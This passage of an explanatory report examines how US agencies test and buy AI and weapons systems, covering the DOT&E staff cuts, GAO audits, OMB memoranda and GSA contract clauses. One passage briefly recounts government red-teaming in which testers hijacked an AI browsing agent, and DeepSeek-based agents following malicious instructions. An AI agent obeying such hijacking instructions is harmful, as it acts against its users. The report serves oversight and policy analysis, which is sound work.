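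### The cuts of May 2025

Hegseth ordered the office to shrink on May 27, 2025. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended all contractor support within seven days.

Reports of the office's earlier size vary. A defense official put it at 94 people, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). CBS News reported 118 civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), drawing on a GAO audit, lists 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled.

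GAO's figures are the best to use because its auditors reviewed the office's own staffing data. By its count, authorized civilian posts fell 76 percent, from 126 to 30, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The common statement that Hegseth cut the office by about half is also right, but it starts from the official's count of 94 and includes military staff. A GAO table lists only 89 civilian posts in May 2025, perhaps because it omits units the office later abolished. Nobody has explained why the official counted 82 civilians when GAO found 106 filled posts.

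GAO's audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 30, 2026), concludes that the cuts limit the "depth and breadth" of the office's oversight. Staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They feared that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

Some of the damage came from ending the contracts. A nonprofit institute managed the office's raw test data, and when its contract ended, staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months. The office also lost secure rooms it needed for classified work. GAO did find that the changes had streamlined some processes.

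DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later. Some of the missing programs had finished testing, merged or ended, but other removals are harder to explain. The office dropped a new chemical-weapons detector in July 2025 because its development had stabilized, although the program hadn't finished retesting its repairs. The office also stopped overseeing operational tests of the Army's new XM7 rifle, even though it had found in its previous annual report that the rifle, with its computerized sight, was unlikely to complete a 72-hour mission without a critical failure.

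Oversight is thinnest on the fast track. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programs, even though Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. DOT&E's staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the fast track to avoid testing requirements. GAO did not confirm any case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected fault, but DOT&E is unlikely to find such a case among the roughly 95 programs it doesn't look at.

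The annual report gives one small example of the effect. In August 2025, DOT&E was too short of staff to observe testers assessing the cybersecurity of the cloud office software the department uses.

### Was the work duplicated?

The department argues that much of the office's work repeated what others did, and describes its aim as removing "redundancy in the defense acquisition system" (MeriTalk, *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*). Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the deployment of good systems, and that removing them would save over $300 million a year. The services do have their own testers, and having a second set of officials review the same plans takes time and money.

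An independent check is supposed to duplicate some work, however. Army offices and DOT&E examined the same data on the Sergeant York, and only DOT&E's verdict led to cancellation. To prove that the duplication was wasteful, the department would need to show that the second opinion rarely differed from the first or rarely mattered.

It hasn't published such an analysis. Congress gave DOT&E 60 days from the passage of a 2026 spending law to report how the reorganization had affected testing, but it had not done so by May. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats who oppose the cuts, asked Hegseth in August for the studies behind them. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites anonymous sources who said that the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the president's missile-defense project, had helped to trigger the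 cut.

By the end of July 2026, the department had also removed DOT&E's annual reports from public view. An official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry has some basis, since AI is good at combining scattered facts. But the reports were unclassified and had been public for years, so an adversary probably has copies. In mid-August, POGO found the files still on the department's website, though no longer linked, and republished them.

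Keeping the reports from the public may also give vendors less reason to fix faults. A bad report can cost a company sales to other governments if it is public, but mostly affects the current customer if only officials can read it.

### Military guidance on testing AI

The AI manual of December 2024 is sensible and fairly demanding. It divides data into four sets. Developers train a model on the first, adjust it with the second and share the third with testers to check the finished model. The fourth, the independent test set, contains no cases from the others, and testers may not show it to the developers. It must resemble real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include cases unlike the training data.

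Even if the model scores well on those data, testers must also evaluate it inside the complete weapon, with the people operating it. They measure how often it does its task correctly, how often it does something unintended, how quickly it responds and how much work it can handle. In the launcher example, the last two measurements would have exposed the queue of 119 objects.

The manual leaves out much of what the department is now buying. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and it "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI." It therefore usually covers target recognition but does not cover the chatbots and agents on GenAI.mil. The plan was to extend the manual when testing methods matured, which was reasonable in 2024, before millions of people in the department had access to these tools.

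I found no sign of an extension. The manual implements *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), a general Department of Defense instruction on operational testing. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which has entries up to April 2026, lists no newer version of the instruction. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier tests that developers run against technical requirements.

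The services also differ on how much evidence is enough. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy officer, finds no joint standard for sample sizes, statistical methods or hostile test scenarios, even at similar levels of risk. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts engine failures and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers would not even have to read the Air Force's results. Until the services adopt the common framework for assessing models that the fiscal 2026 defense act requires, a vendor may have to prove the same thing several times, and a buyer can't easily compare two services' certificates.

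DOT&E's March 2026 report describes the problem of testing AI mainly as a shortage of people and facilities. It calls for experts in software integration and data analysis to measure the risks of AI-enabled systems, and for simulated ranges for testing autonomous ones. DOT&E also plans to study where recent staff cuts have left gaps in expertise. One of the two directorates it abolished had handled emerging technologies.

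### Testing by consent

Civilian agencies have no counterpart to DOT&E. The closest equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release so that it could test them and suggest improvements.

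The center mostly studies the model itself, including whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and how easily an outsider can hijack it. It doesn't measure, for example, how many wrong decisions a benefits clerk makes in a week of working with the model.

| | DOT&E | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Access | By law, for programs it oversees | By agreement with the developer, except for models anyone can obtain |
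| Subject of the test | A unit using the complete system on a mission | A model's abilities and security weaknesses |
| Opponent | Opposing forces and hostile cyber teams | Testers who try to hijack or misuse the model |
| Effect on a purchase | Full production of a major weapon waits for the report | None unless an agency chooses to use the results |

Testing by consent can work well when a company wants help. In 2025 OpenAI gave the center early access to ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and acts for its user. According to OpenAI, the center's testers found two security flaws and combined them with a hijacking technique into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Under the disclosure model, the company had little to lose from the discovery because no large sale depended on the result.

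If agencies began to choose vendors by the center's findings, a company that expected a poor score could decline to take part or limit what the testers saw. The center can test models whose weights are public without the company's cooperation. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on the most secure of them were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions.

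An agency could press vendors to allow the test by refusing to consider any that had not. It would still have to run its own operational test. A central laboratory can save agencies a lot of repeated work by examining a model's general weaknesses once for all of them, but finding out whether FEMA's analysts notice a mobile home the model has missed requires a test with those analysts.

### How much delay does testing cause?

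Critics of independent testing complain that it slows down weapons that are already late. GAO gives them some support, reporting that program officials often blame delays on problems found in testing.

But a delay after a test can be caused by the faults it found rather than by the test itself, as happened with the chemical detector. The detector's final phase of testing began in January 2024, and the main operational test was over by August. The Army did not plan to decide on full production until March 2026, about 19 months later. In that time, the program changed the software to detect more agents and raise fewer false alarms, dealt with overheating and began retesting. Without the operational test, soldiers might have received the detector sooner, but with those problems.

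In fiscal 2025 DOT&E approved 87 test plans and rejected one, so there is little evidence that it delays programs by rejecting their plans. Those figures don't include the time programs spent negotiating before approval, so the real burden is somewhat larger. I know of no published estimate of how many months independent operational testing adds to an average program.

The office's reports can be slow. Testers tried the health record's billing software in fiscal 2023, but DOT&E didn't publish its evaluation until February 2025, at least 16 months after the test. By then, the program had dealt with several of the findings, and the software had reached every major military hospital and clinic. The wait therefore didn't delay deployment, but the result was arguably worse than a delay because the evaluation came too late to influence the decision to install the software.

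Another frequent complaint is about how long it takes to authorize software for a military network, which is a separate process from operational testing. Courtney puts the time at three to six months or more, which is incompatible with Hegseth's target of deploying new AI models within 30 days. This authorization is mainly a security review, so cutting DOT&E does not shorten it.

In December 2025 GAO recommended that testers help shape a program's acquisition strategy from the start, when faults are cheaper to fix. The department agreed but had not changed its policies by March 2026. DOT&E also wants to combine vendor, developmental and operational tests instead of running them one after another. That could save months, but it would sacrifice independence if the independent testers only collect results the vendor has chosen, rather than helping to design the early trials.

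Testers can't run even a fast operational test on every new model within 30 days, particularly with a few dozen staff. They could put the launcher software through one full exercise before the Army places a large order. After that, they could run each update on the withheld images and test in the field again when the scores shift, the enemy changes its camouflage or the unit starts using the software for something else.

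## What do current rules require of agencies that buy AI?

Civilian agencies have no operational test office, so purchasing rules largely determine whether anyone tests an AI system before an agency pays for it. The main federal rules are in two memoranda that Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), signed on April 3, 2025. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-22, covers how agencies buy AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, covers how they use it.

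Both memoranda mix requirements with advice. Agencies have to follow the provisions that use "must," but they can decline to follow those that use "should" or "encouraged." Summaries of the memoranda don't always preserve this distinction.

### Must agencies test before they buy?

Vought's memorandum M-25-22 says that agencies evaluating proposals "must, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions." An agency that could have tested a system and didn't has broken this rule. GAO's April 2026 review understates the requirement, saying in a table that agencies are "encouraged" to test and elsewhere that they "should."

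The rule doesn't set a number of test cases, an acceptable failure rate or a pass mark, so an agency can get a bad test result and sign the contract anyway. It also doesn't specify who has to run the test, so a vendor's demonstration in front of officials might count.

During market research, agencies "should," but don't have to, seek demonstrations and tests that closely reflect real use, including on their own networks, "where practicable." Officials buying a storm-damage model could test it on photographs of just ten wrecked mobile homes and argue that they had no time for more.

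### What the contract has to contain

M-25-22 sets firmer rules for the period after the award. The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter, and the vendor must provide the access and time needed. In any independent evaluation, the agency must use test data that it has defined itself. Those data "should not be accessible to the vendor," but this is a recommendation, not a requirement.

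An agency may instead let the vendor run the tests when that is "most appropriate." The agency must then monitor the testing closely and, if practicable, require results detailed enough for others to reproduce. The contract must describe the vendor's test procedures and can't prohibit the agency from sharing the results internally.

The terms most likely to affect a vendor's behavior are optional. Vought encourages agencies to require that vendors meet a performance standard before they deploy a new version and return to the old version if the new one falls short. Vought also encourages agencies to tie part of vendors' pay to performance and says they should "consider" asking for notice of new features.

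Contracts must also protect against vendor lock-in, but agencies can choose how. The options include portable data and models, rights to code written under the contract, and help with transferring knowledge to a new vendor. Where practicable, agencies should also decide before launch what would make them stop using a system, so that they have a standard to apply later, when managers may be reluctant to admit failure.

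These rules apply to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to options that agencies exercise after that date, so an agency renewing an old contract has to bring it up to the new standard. The rules don't apply to intelligence agencies, to AI that is part of a national security system, or to common commercial products that contain some AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar.

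### Extra duties for high-impact uses

Memorandum M-25-21 adds duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. It lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis, detecting fraud in government services and detecting weapons in law enforcement. The memorandum covers only federal agencies, so it did not apply to Michigan's fraud software or New York's subway scanners, but similar federal systems would be presumed high-impact.

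An agency must test a high-impact AI system before deployment and write an impact assessment that compares it with the existing process. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency then has to monitor the system, train its operators and, when appropriate, offer people a human review of decisions that harm them. Since April 2026 agencies have had to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

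The main weakness is that the agency can sign a large contract and announce a launch date before it finishes this test, which is required only before deployment. The independent reviewer examines the assessment but doesn't have to repeat the test.

M-25-21 allows an agency without access to the model to test it by sending questions and observing the answers, which is a reasonable method. But it also allows the agency to give its evaluation data to the vendor and get the results back, which conflicts with M-25-22's advice to keep such data from the vendor. A vendor that has the data could run the test several times and report only the best score.

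The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. The officer must also certify any pilot exempted from these requirements.

Neither memorandum requires vendors to list known faults. M-25-21 encourages agencies, where practicable, to document a system's known limitations and to check that vendors haven't trained on the test data. The Federation of American Scientists finds that the memorandum's flexible approach makes consistent implementation harder because each agency has to build much of its own compliance system.

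### The General Services Administration's clause

The memoranda are addressed to agencies, so they affect vendors only through contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA) has now written a standard clause. The first public draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), said contracting officers "must insert" the clause in contracts for AI capabilities. The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the draft clause as the most comprehensive attempt so far to define AI contractors' obligations to the government.

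GSA narrowed the clause in June after companies objected. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA dropped a ban on foreign AI and a license for "any lawful Government purpose," and stated that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. The June draft kept a requirement for "unbiased AI principles," which came from a July 2025 executive order and December 2025 OMB guidance. That guidance imposed documentation and disclosure duties on AI contractors, but it mainly addressed ideological bias rather than failure rates.

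GSA issued the final clause in autumn 2026, and it took effect on October 19. The clause is a "class deviation," which GSA can use as policy before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it on November 6 in its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies across the government order from.

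The clause covers only large language models and products built on them, such as chatbots and agents, so it excludes a damage model that only classifies photographs. It covers AI-enabled document tools, including some that M-25-22 exempts as common commercial products.

The contractor must tell the government within seven days of identifying a material change that degrades the model's performance or truthfulness, weakens its safeguards or increases its bias. The notice must also describe how the contractor evaluated the change and what harm it found, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026). Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The law firm PilieroMazza called this term in the June draft far less burdensome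 than its earlier version.

The contractor has lighter obligations if another company controls the model. It must pass on that company's notice that the model will be retired within five business days, and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. An agency that buys through a reseller may therefore have no period when both models are available.

The government can also run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it. This could find faults that a test of the basic model would miss, such as a badly configured document search. But as Zava points out, a buyer without its own set of test cases gets no use from the evaluation period.

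GSA's AI contract clause requires much less disclosure of faults than it first appears to. Its seven-day reporting rule applies to changes, so a vendor doesn't have to report a weakness the model has had since the award. The seven days begin only when the vendor identifies the problem, so the vendor has a reason not to look for problems. A separate rule requires notice of material violations of the clause within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026). But the vendor promises only "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy, so a high error rate may not be a violation.

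### A right to test, and a right to suspend

The right to run tests could change a vendor's incentives if agencies use it. In the earlier disclosure model, the buyer had a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden fault, so the vendor gained more by hiding it ($80.2 million) than by reporting it ($65 million). If regular government tests before a large renewal raised that chance to 50 percent, hiding the fault would be worth $59.5 million, and the vendor would do better to report it.

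The government's right to suspend the model could remove a vendor's incentive to report faults. Will notes that the June draft allowed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed," while the final clause allows it "at any time." The June wording made it clearer how a vendor that admitted a fault could get the suspension lifted. If vendors expect the buyer to leave after 40 percent of honest reports instead of 30 percent, the value of reporting falls to $55 million, and hiding faults is again worth more. Agencies could avoid this by promising a repair period to vendors that report faults themselves.

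Contractors face a modest financial penalty if the government terminates an order for cause. Their liability for the costs of shutting the system down can't exceed 25 percent of the order's value, which is at most $2.5 million on a $10 million order.

For AI agents, the contractor must also supply a summary of any steps the system records, such as which sources it retrieved. According to the clause, this summary is not a faithful explanation of the model's reasoning. It could still help an agency find out where a booking or payment went wrong without relying on the vendor's account.

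### Defense purchases

Both memoranda exempt national security systems, which include much military AI. The Defense Department's testing guidance covers some of this AI, but not generative AI.

Congress has used defense authorization acts to set rules for civilian agencies as well. The fiscal 2023 act included the Advancing American AI Act, which ordered OMB to find a way to make AI contracts follow its guidance. M-25-22 is part of OMB's response.

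Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 gives a team from across the Defense Department until June 2027 to write a common framework for assessing AI models. Hegseth's order to deploy new models within 30 days came about 17 months before that deadline. Section 1513 calls for security requirements for AI contractors. These should make models harder to steal or tamper with, but they won't measure how often the models are wrong.

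### What GAO found in 13 purchases

GAO's April 2026 review is the best public account of how agencies have bought AI in practice. GAO studied 13 purchases in depth: four each at the Defense Department and DHS, three at Veterans Affairs and two at GSA. It also read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. All of these predate M-25-22, so the review can't show whether the memorandum works. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, and they don't represent federal AI purchases as a whole.

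Officials at these four agencies and the Commerce Department described problems in six areas:

- Experts were scarce. Staff buying a tool to help assess veterans' benefit claims struggled to write criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise.
- Rights to data and software were hard to settle. The officials behind Maven held a two-day meeting on the subject and still wanted more training.
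- Standard purchasing was slow. Staff on the Army's Project Linchpin, which provides infrastructure for military AI, said that five years of development followed by maintenance doesn't suit AI.
- Requirements and contract terms were often vague or out of date. Veterans Affairs' standard security language did not adequately protect veterans' information in the benefits tool.
- Officials did not know which tests to use, before or after the award.
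- Prices were hard to predict. Linchpin officials said that buyers often count the cost of training a model but forget the computing power needed to run it for years.

The shortage of experts makes M-25-22's testing rule harder to follow. The memo requires agencies to assemble teams with varied expertise, but an agency without a data scientist may depend on the vendor to design the test.

FEMA ran into several of these problems with Planning Assistance for Resilient Communities, its generative AI tool for drafting parts of local disaster plans. Awarding a new contract would have made FEMA miss its deadlines, so it used an existing one, which limited the AI terms it could add. As a result, it could not require the vendor to test and improve the planning features after the award. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026, but GAO doesn't say why.

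The deadline was a real constraint, and an existing contract was the obvious way to meet it. But this tool should have been tested, because a bad hazard plan can look competent. GSA's new clause would have solved part of the problem by letting FEMA run its own tests, though FEMA still could not have made the vendor run any. M-25-22 might not have helped if FEMA had placed a new order under an old contract without exercising an option, since the memorandum doesn't clearly cover that case.

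None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it learned from buying AI, and their policies didn't require it. M-25-22 requires GSA to build a shared library of contract terms and other resources, but says only that agencies "should" contribute. Officials at all four agencies told GAO that they had been left to work out on their own how to buy AI. GAO recommended that each agency require staff to record lessons, and all four agreed. DHS planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

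At present, a fault that one agency finds may not hurt the vendor's sales to the next. If agencies shared better records, vendors would lose more by hiding faults. But the records could also hurt vendors that disclose faults, unless they show which faults the vendor reported first.

### Bulk deals and one-dollar chatbots

An agency can also acquire AI without most of the usual steps. In April 2025 GSA launched OneGov, a program that negotiates with technology companies for the whole government. That August GSA announced agreements with introductory prices of $1 per agency from OpenAI and Anthropic, and 47 cents from Google.

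M-25-22 requires agencies to test AI systems when they evaluate proposals. An agency that accepts a ready-made offer may have no competing proposals to evaluate, and it may never have written down what it needs. A price of one dollar is also far below the level at which federal buyers normally have to seek competing quotes. A chatbot can therefore reach thousands of employees before anyone has decided what error rate is acceptable.

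The larger commitment comes at renewal. If an agency gives 20,000 employees a chatbot for $1 for the first year and the vendor then charges $25 per person per month, renewal costs $6 million a year. By then staff may have built their work around the chatbot. The prospect of that revenue also gives the vendor a reason not to mention the chatbot's faults during the first year.

OMB has given agencies mixed guidance on such deals. In a footnote to M-25-22, Vought suggests that agencies could favor vendors that don't use bulk pricing, minimum spending or exclusive discounts to concentrate business with one company. But three months later, OMB directed agencies to consolidate their purchasing through GSA. The two policies are compatible if GSA keeps several vendors available, as it has tried to do with OneGov.

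Cheap deals are close to free trials, so an agency that tests the chatbot during the introductory year can leave before it has spent much. A senior GSA official warned agencies not to commit to the AI equivalent of AltaVista, a search engine that Google displaced, and a short, low-priced contract is one way to avoid that. M-25-21's testing rules also apply to high-impact uses at any price. These deals become a problem when an agency spends the year measuring how many people use the chatbot instead of how often it makes errors.

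Vendors can also add AI to a product that an agency already wants. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot GSA had not asked for. GAO notes that this can bring agencies new features sooner, but without AI terms in the contract, they are more likely to face unexpected costs and declining reliability.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) are advisory. They recommend that public buyers assess their data before starting procurement, involve people with different kinds of expertise, consider the technology's limitations when comparing bids, avoid vendor lock-in, and test models throughout their life to keep them accurate.

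A more forceful British rule, in the Procurement Act 2023, isn't specific to AI. For a contract worth more than £5 million, buyers must normally set and publish at least three performance indicators, and publish the vendor's results at least once a year. These results would alert other customers to an unreliable model if one indicator were the error rate in an independent test, but not if all three measured delivery dates and help-desk response times.

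The EU's model contractual clauses for AI, which a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated in 2025, are voluntary, but they bind the vendor once a buyer adds them to a contract. The version for high-risk systems requires the vendor to test the system before delivery, in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. The vendor must also document known and foreseeable risks. If it has reason to think the system no longer meets the clauses, it must correct the problem and tell the buyer.

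The model clauses come closer than the American rules to requiring vendors to disclose faults. But the vendor runs the test, and delivery can come long after the contract is awarded. The clauses also leave acceptance, payment and liability to the rest of the contract, although these terms largely determine what a vendor loses by admitting a fault.

| | OMB memoranda | GSA clause | UK guidelines | EU model clauses, high-risk version |
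|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before award | Required as far as practicable | Not required | Advice to consider limitations when comparing bids | Vendor tests before delivery, possibly after award |
| Disclosure of known faults | Agencies encouraged to document limitations | Only changes that make the model worse, or violations of the clause | Advice to ask about limitations | Vendor documents known risks and reports failures to meet the clauses |
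| Notice of model changes | Agencies should consider requiring notice of new features | Within seven days of identifying a harmful change | No set period | Vendor keeps documentation up to date |
| Monitoring | Contract must allow it | Government may run its own tests | Advice to keep testing | Vendor manages risks throughout, and the buyer may audit |
| Exit | Contract must address lock-in | Government may suspend use, and vendor deletes government data | Advice to avoid lock-in | Vendor hands over agreed data sets |

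### Which rules would change a vendor's choice?

A vendor has more reason to report a fault if a rule makes the buyer more likely to find it anyway, or makes reporting it honestly less harmful to the vendor. By that standard, the most useful American rules are M-25-22's test before award and GSA's right to test the system in use. Both depend on the agency having its own test cases and someone to check the answers. M-25-22's advice to keep the cases secret matters as much as the test itself, and OMB could easily make it a requirement.

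M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that does not comply with its rules. This requirement may deter companies from selling weak products, but a vendor has more reason to say nothing about problems if it expects any honest report to end the use of its system. The memorandum lets an agency resume use once it has fixed the problem, and contracts should make that clear to vendors.

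The impact assessment mainly influences officials. A manager who has to sign a statement accepting a risk can't easily claim later that nobody mentioned it. Signing such a statement might have helped with Canada's Phoenix payroll system, which managers launched despite warnings. The assessment does little to make a vendor reveal a fault that the agency hasn't found.

Many of the other requirements are paperwork that does little to change vendors' incentives. GSA's clause requires contractors to collect attestations from subcontractors and document how carefully they chose those subcontractors. This may protect government data, but a vendor can meet these requirements without measuring an error rate. Agencies' AI strategies and compliance plans have even less effect on what a vendor decides to report.

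The most obvious gap is that vendors have no duty to list known failures before the award and keep the list current. Vendors would object that a chatbot has too many possible failures to list, so GSA could limit the duty to failures the vendor has measured or confirmed in the uses named in the contract. GSA could also add a repair period and an independent test.

More mandatory terms would deter some companies, and small agencies may not be able to enforce the terms they already have. No agency will spend $100,000 testing a chatbot that costs $1. GSA already tests leading models for its USAi platform, so it could test each OneGov chatbot on common office tasks and share the error rates with every agency before renewal. Each agency would then need to test the chatbot only on tasks specific to its own work.
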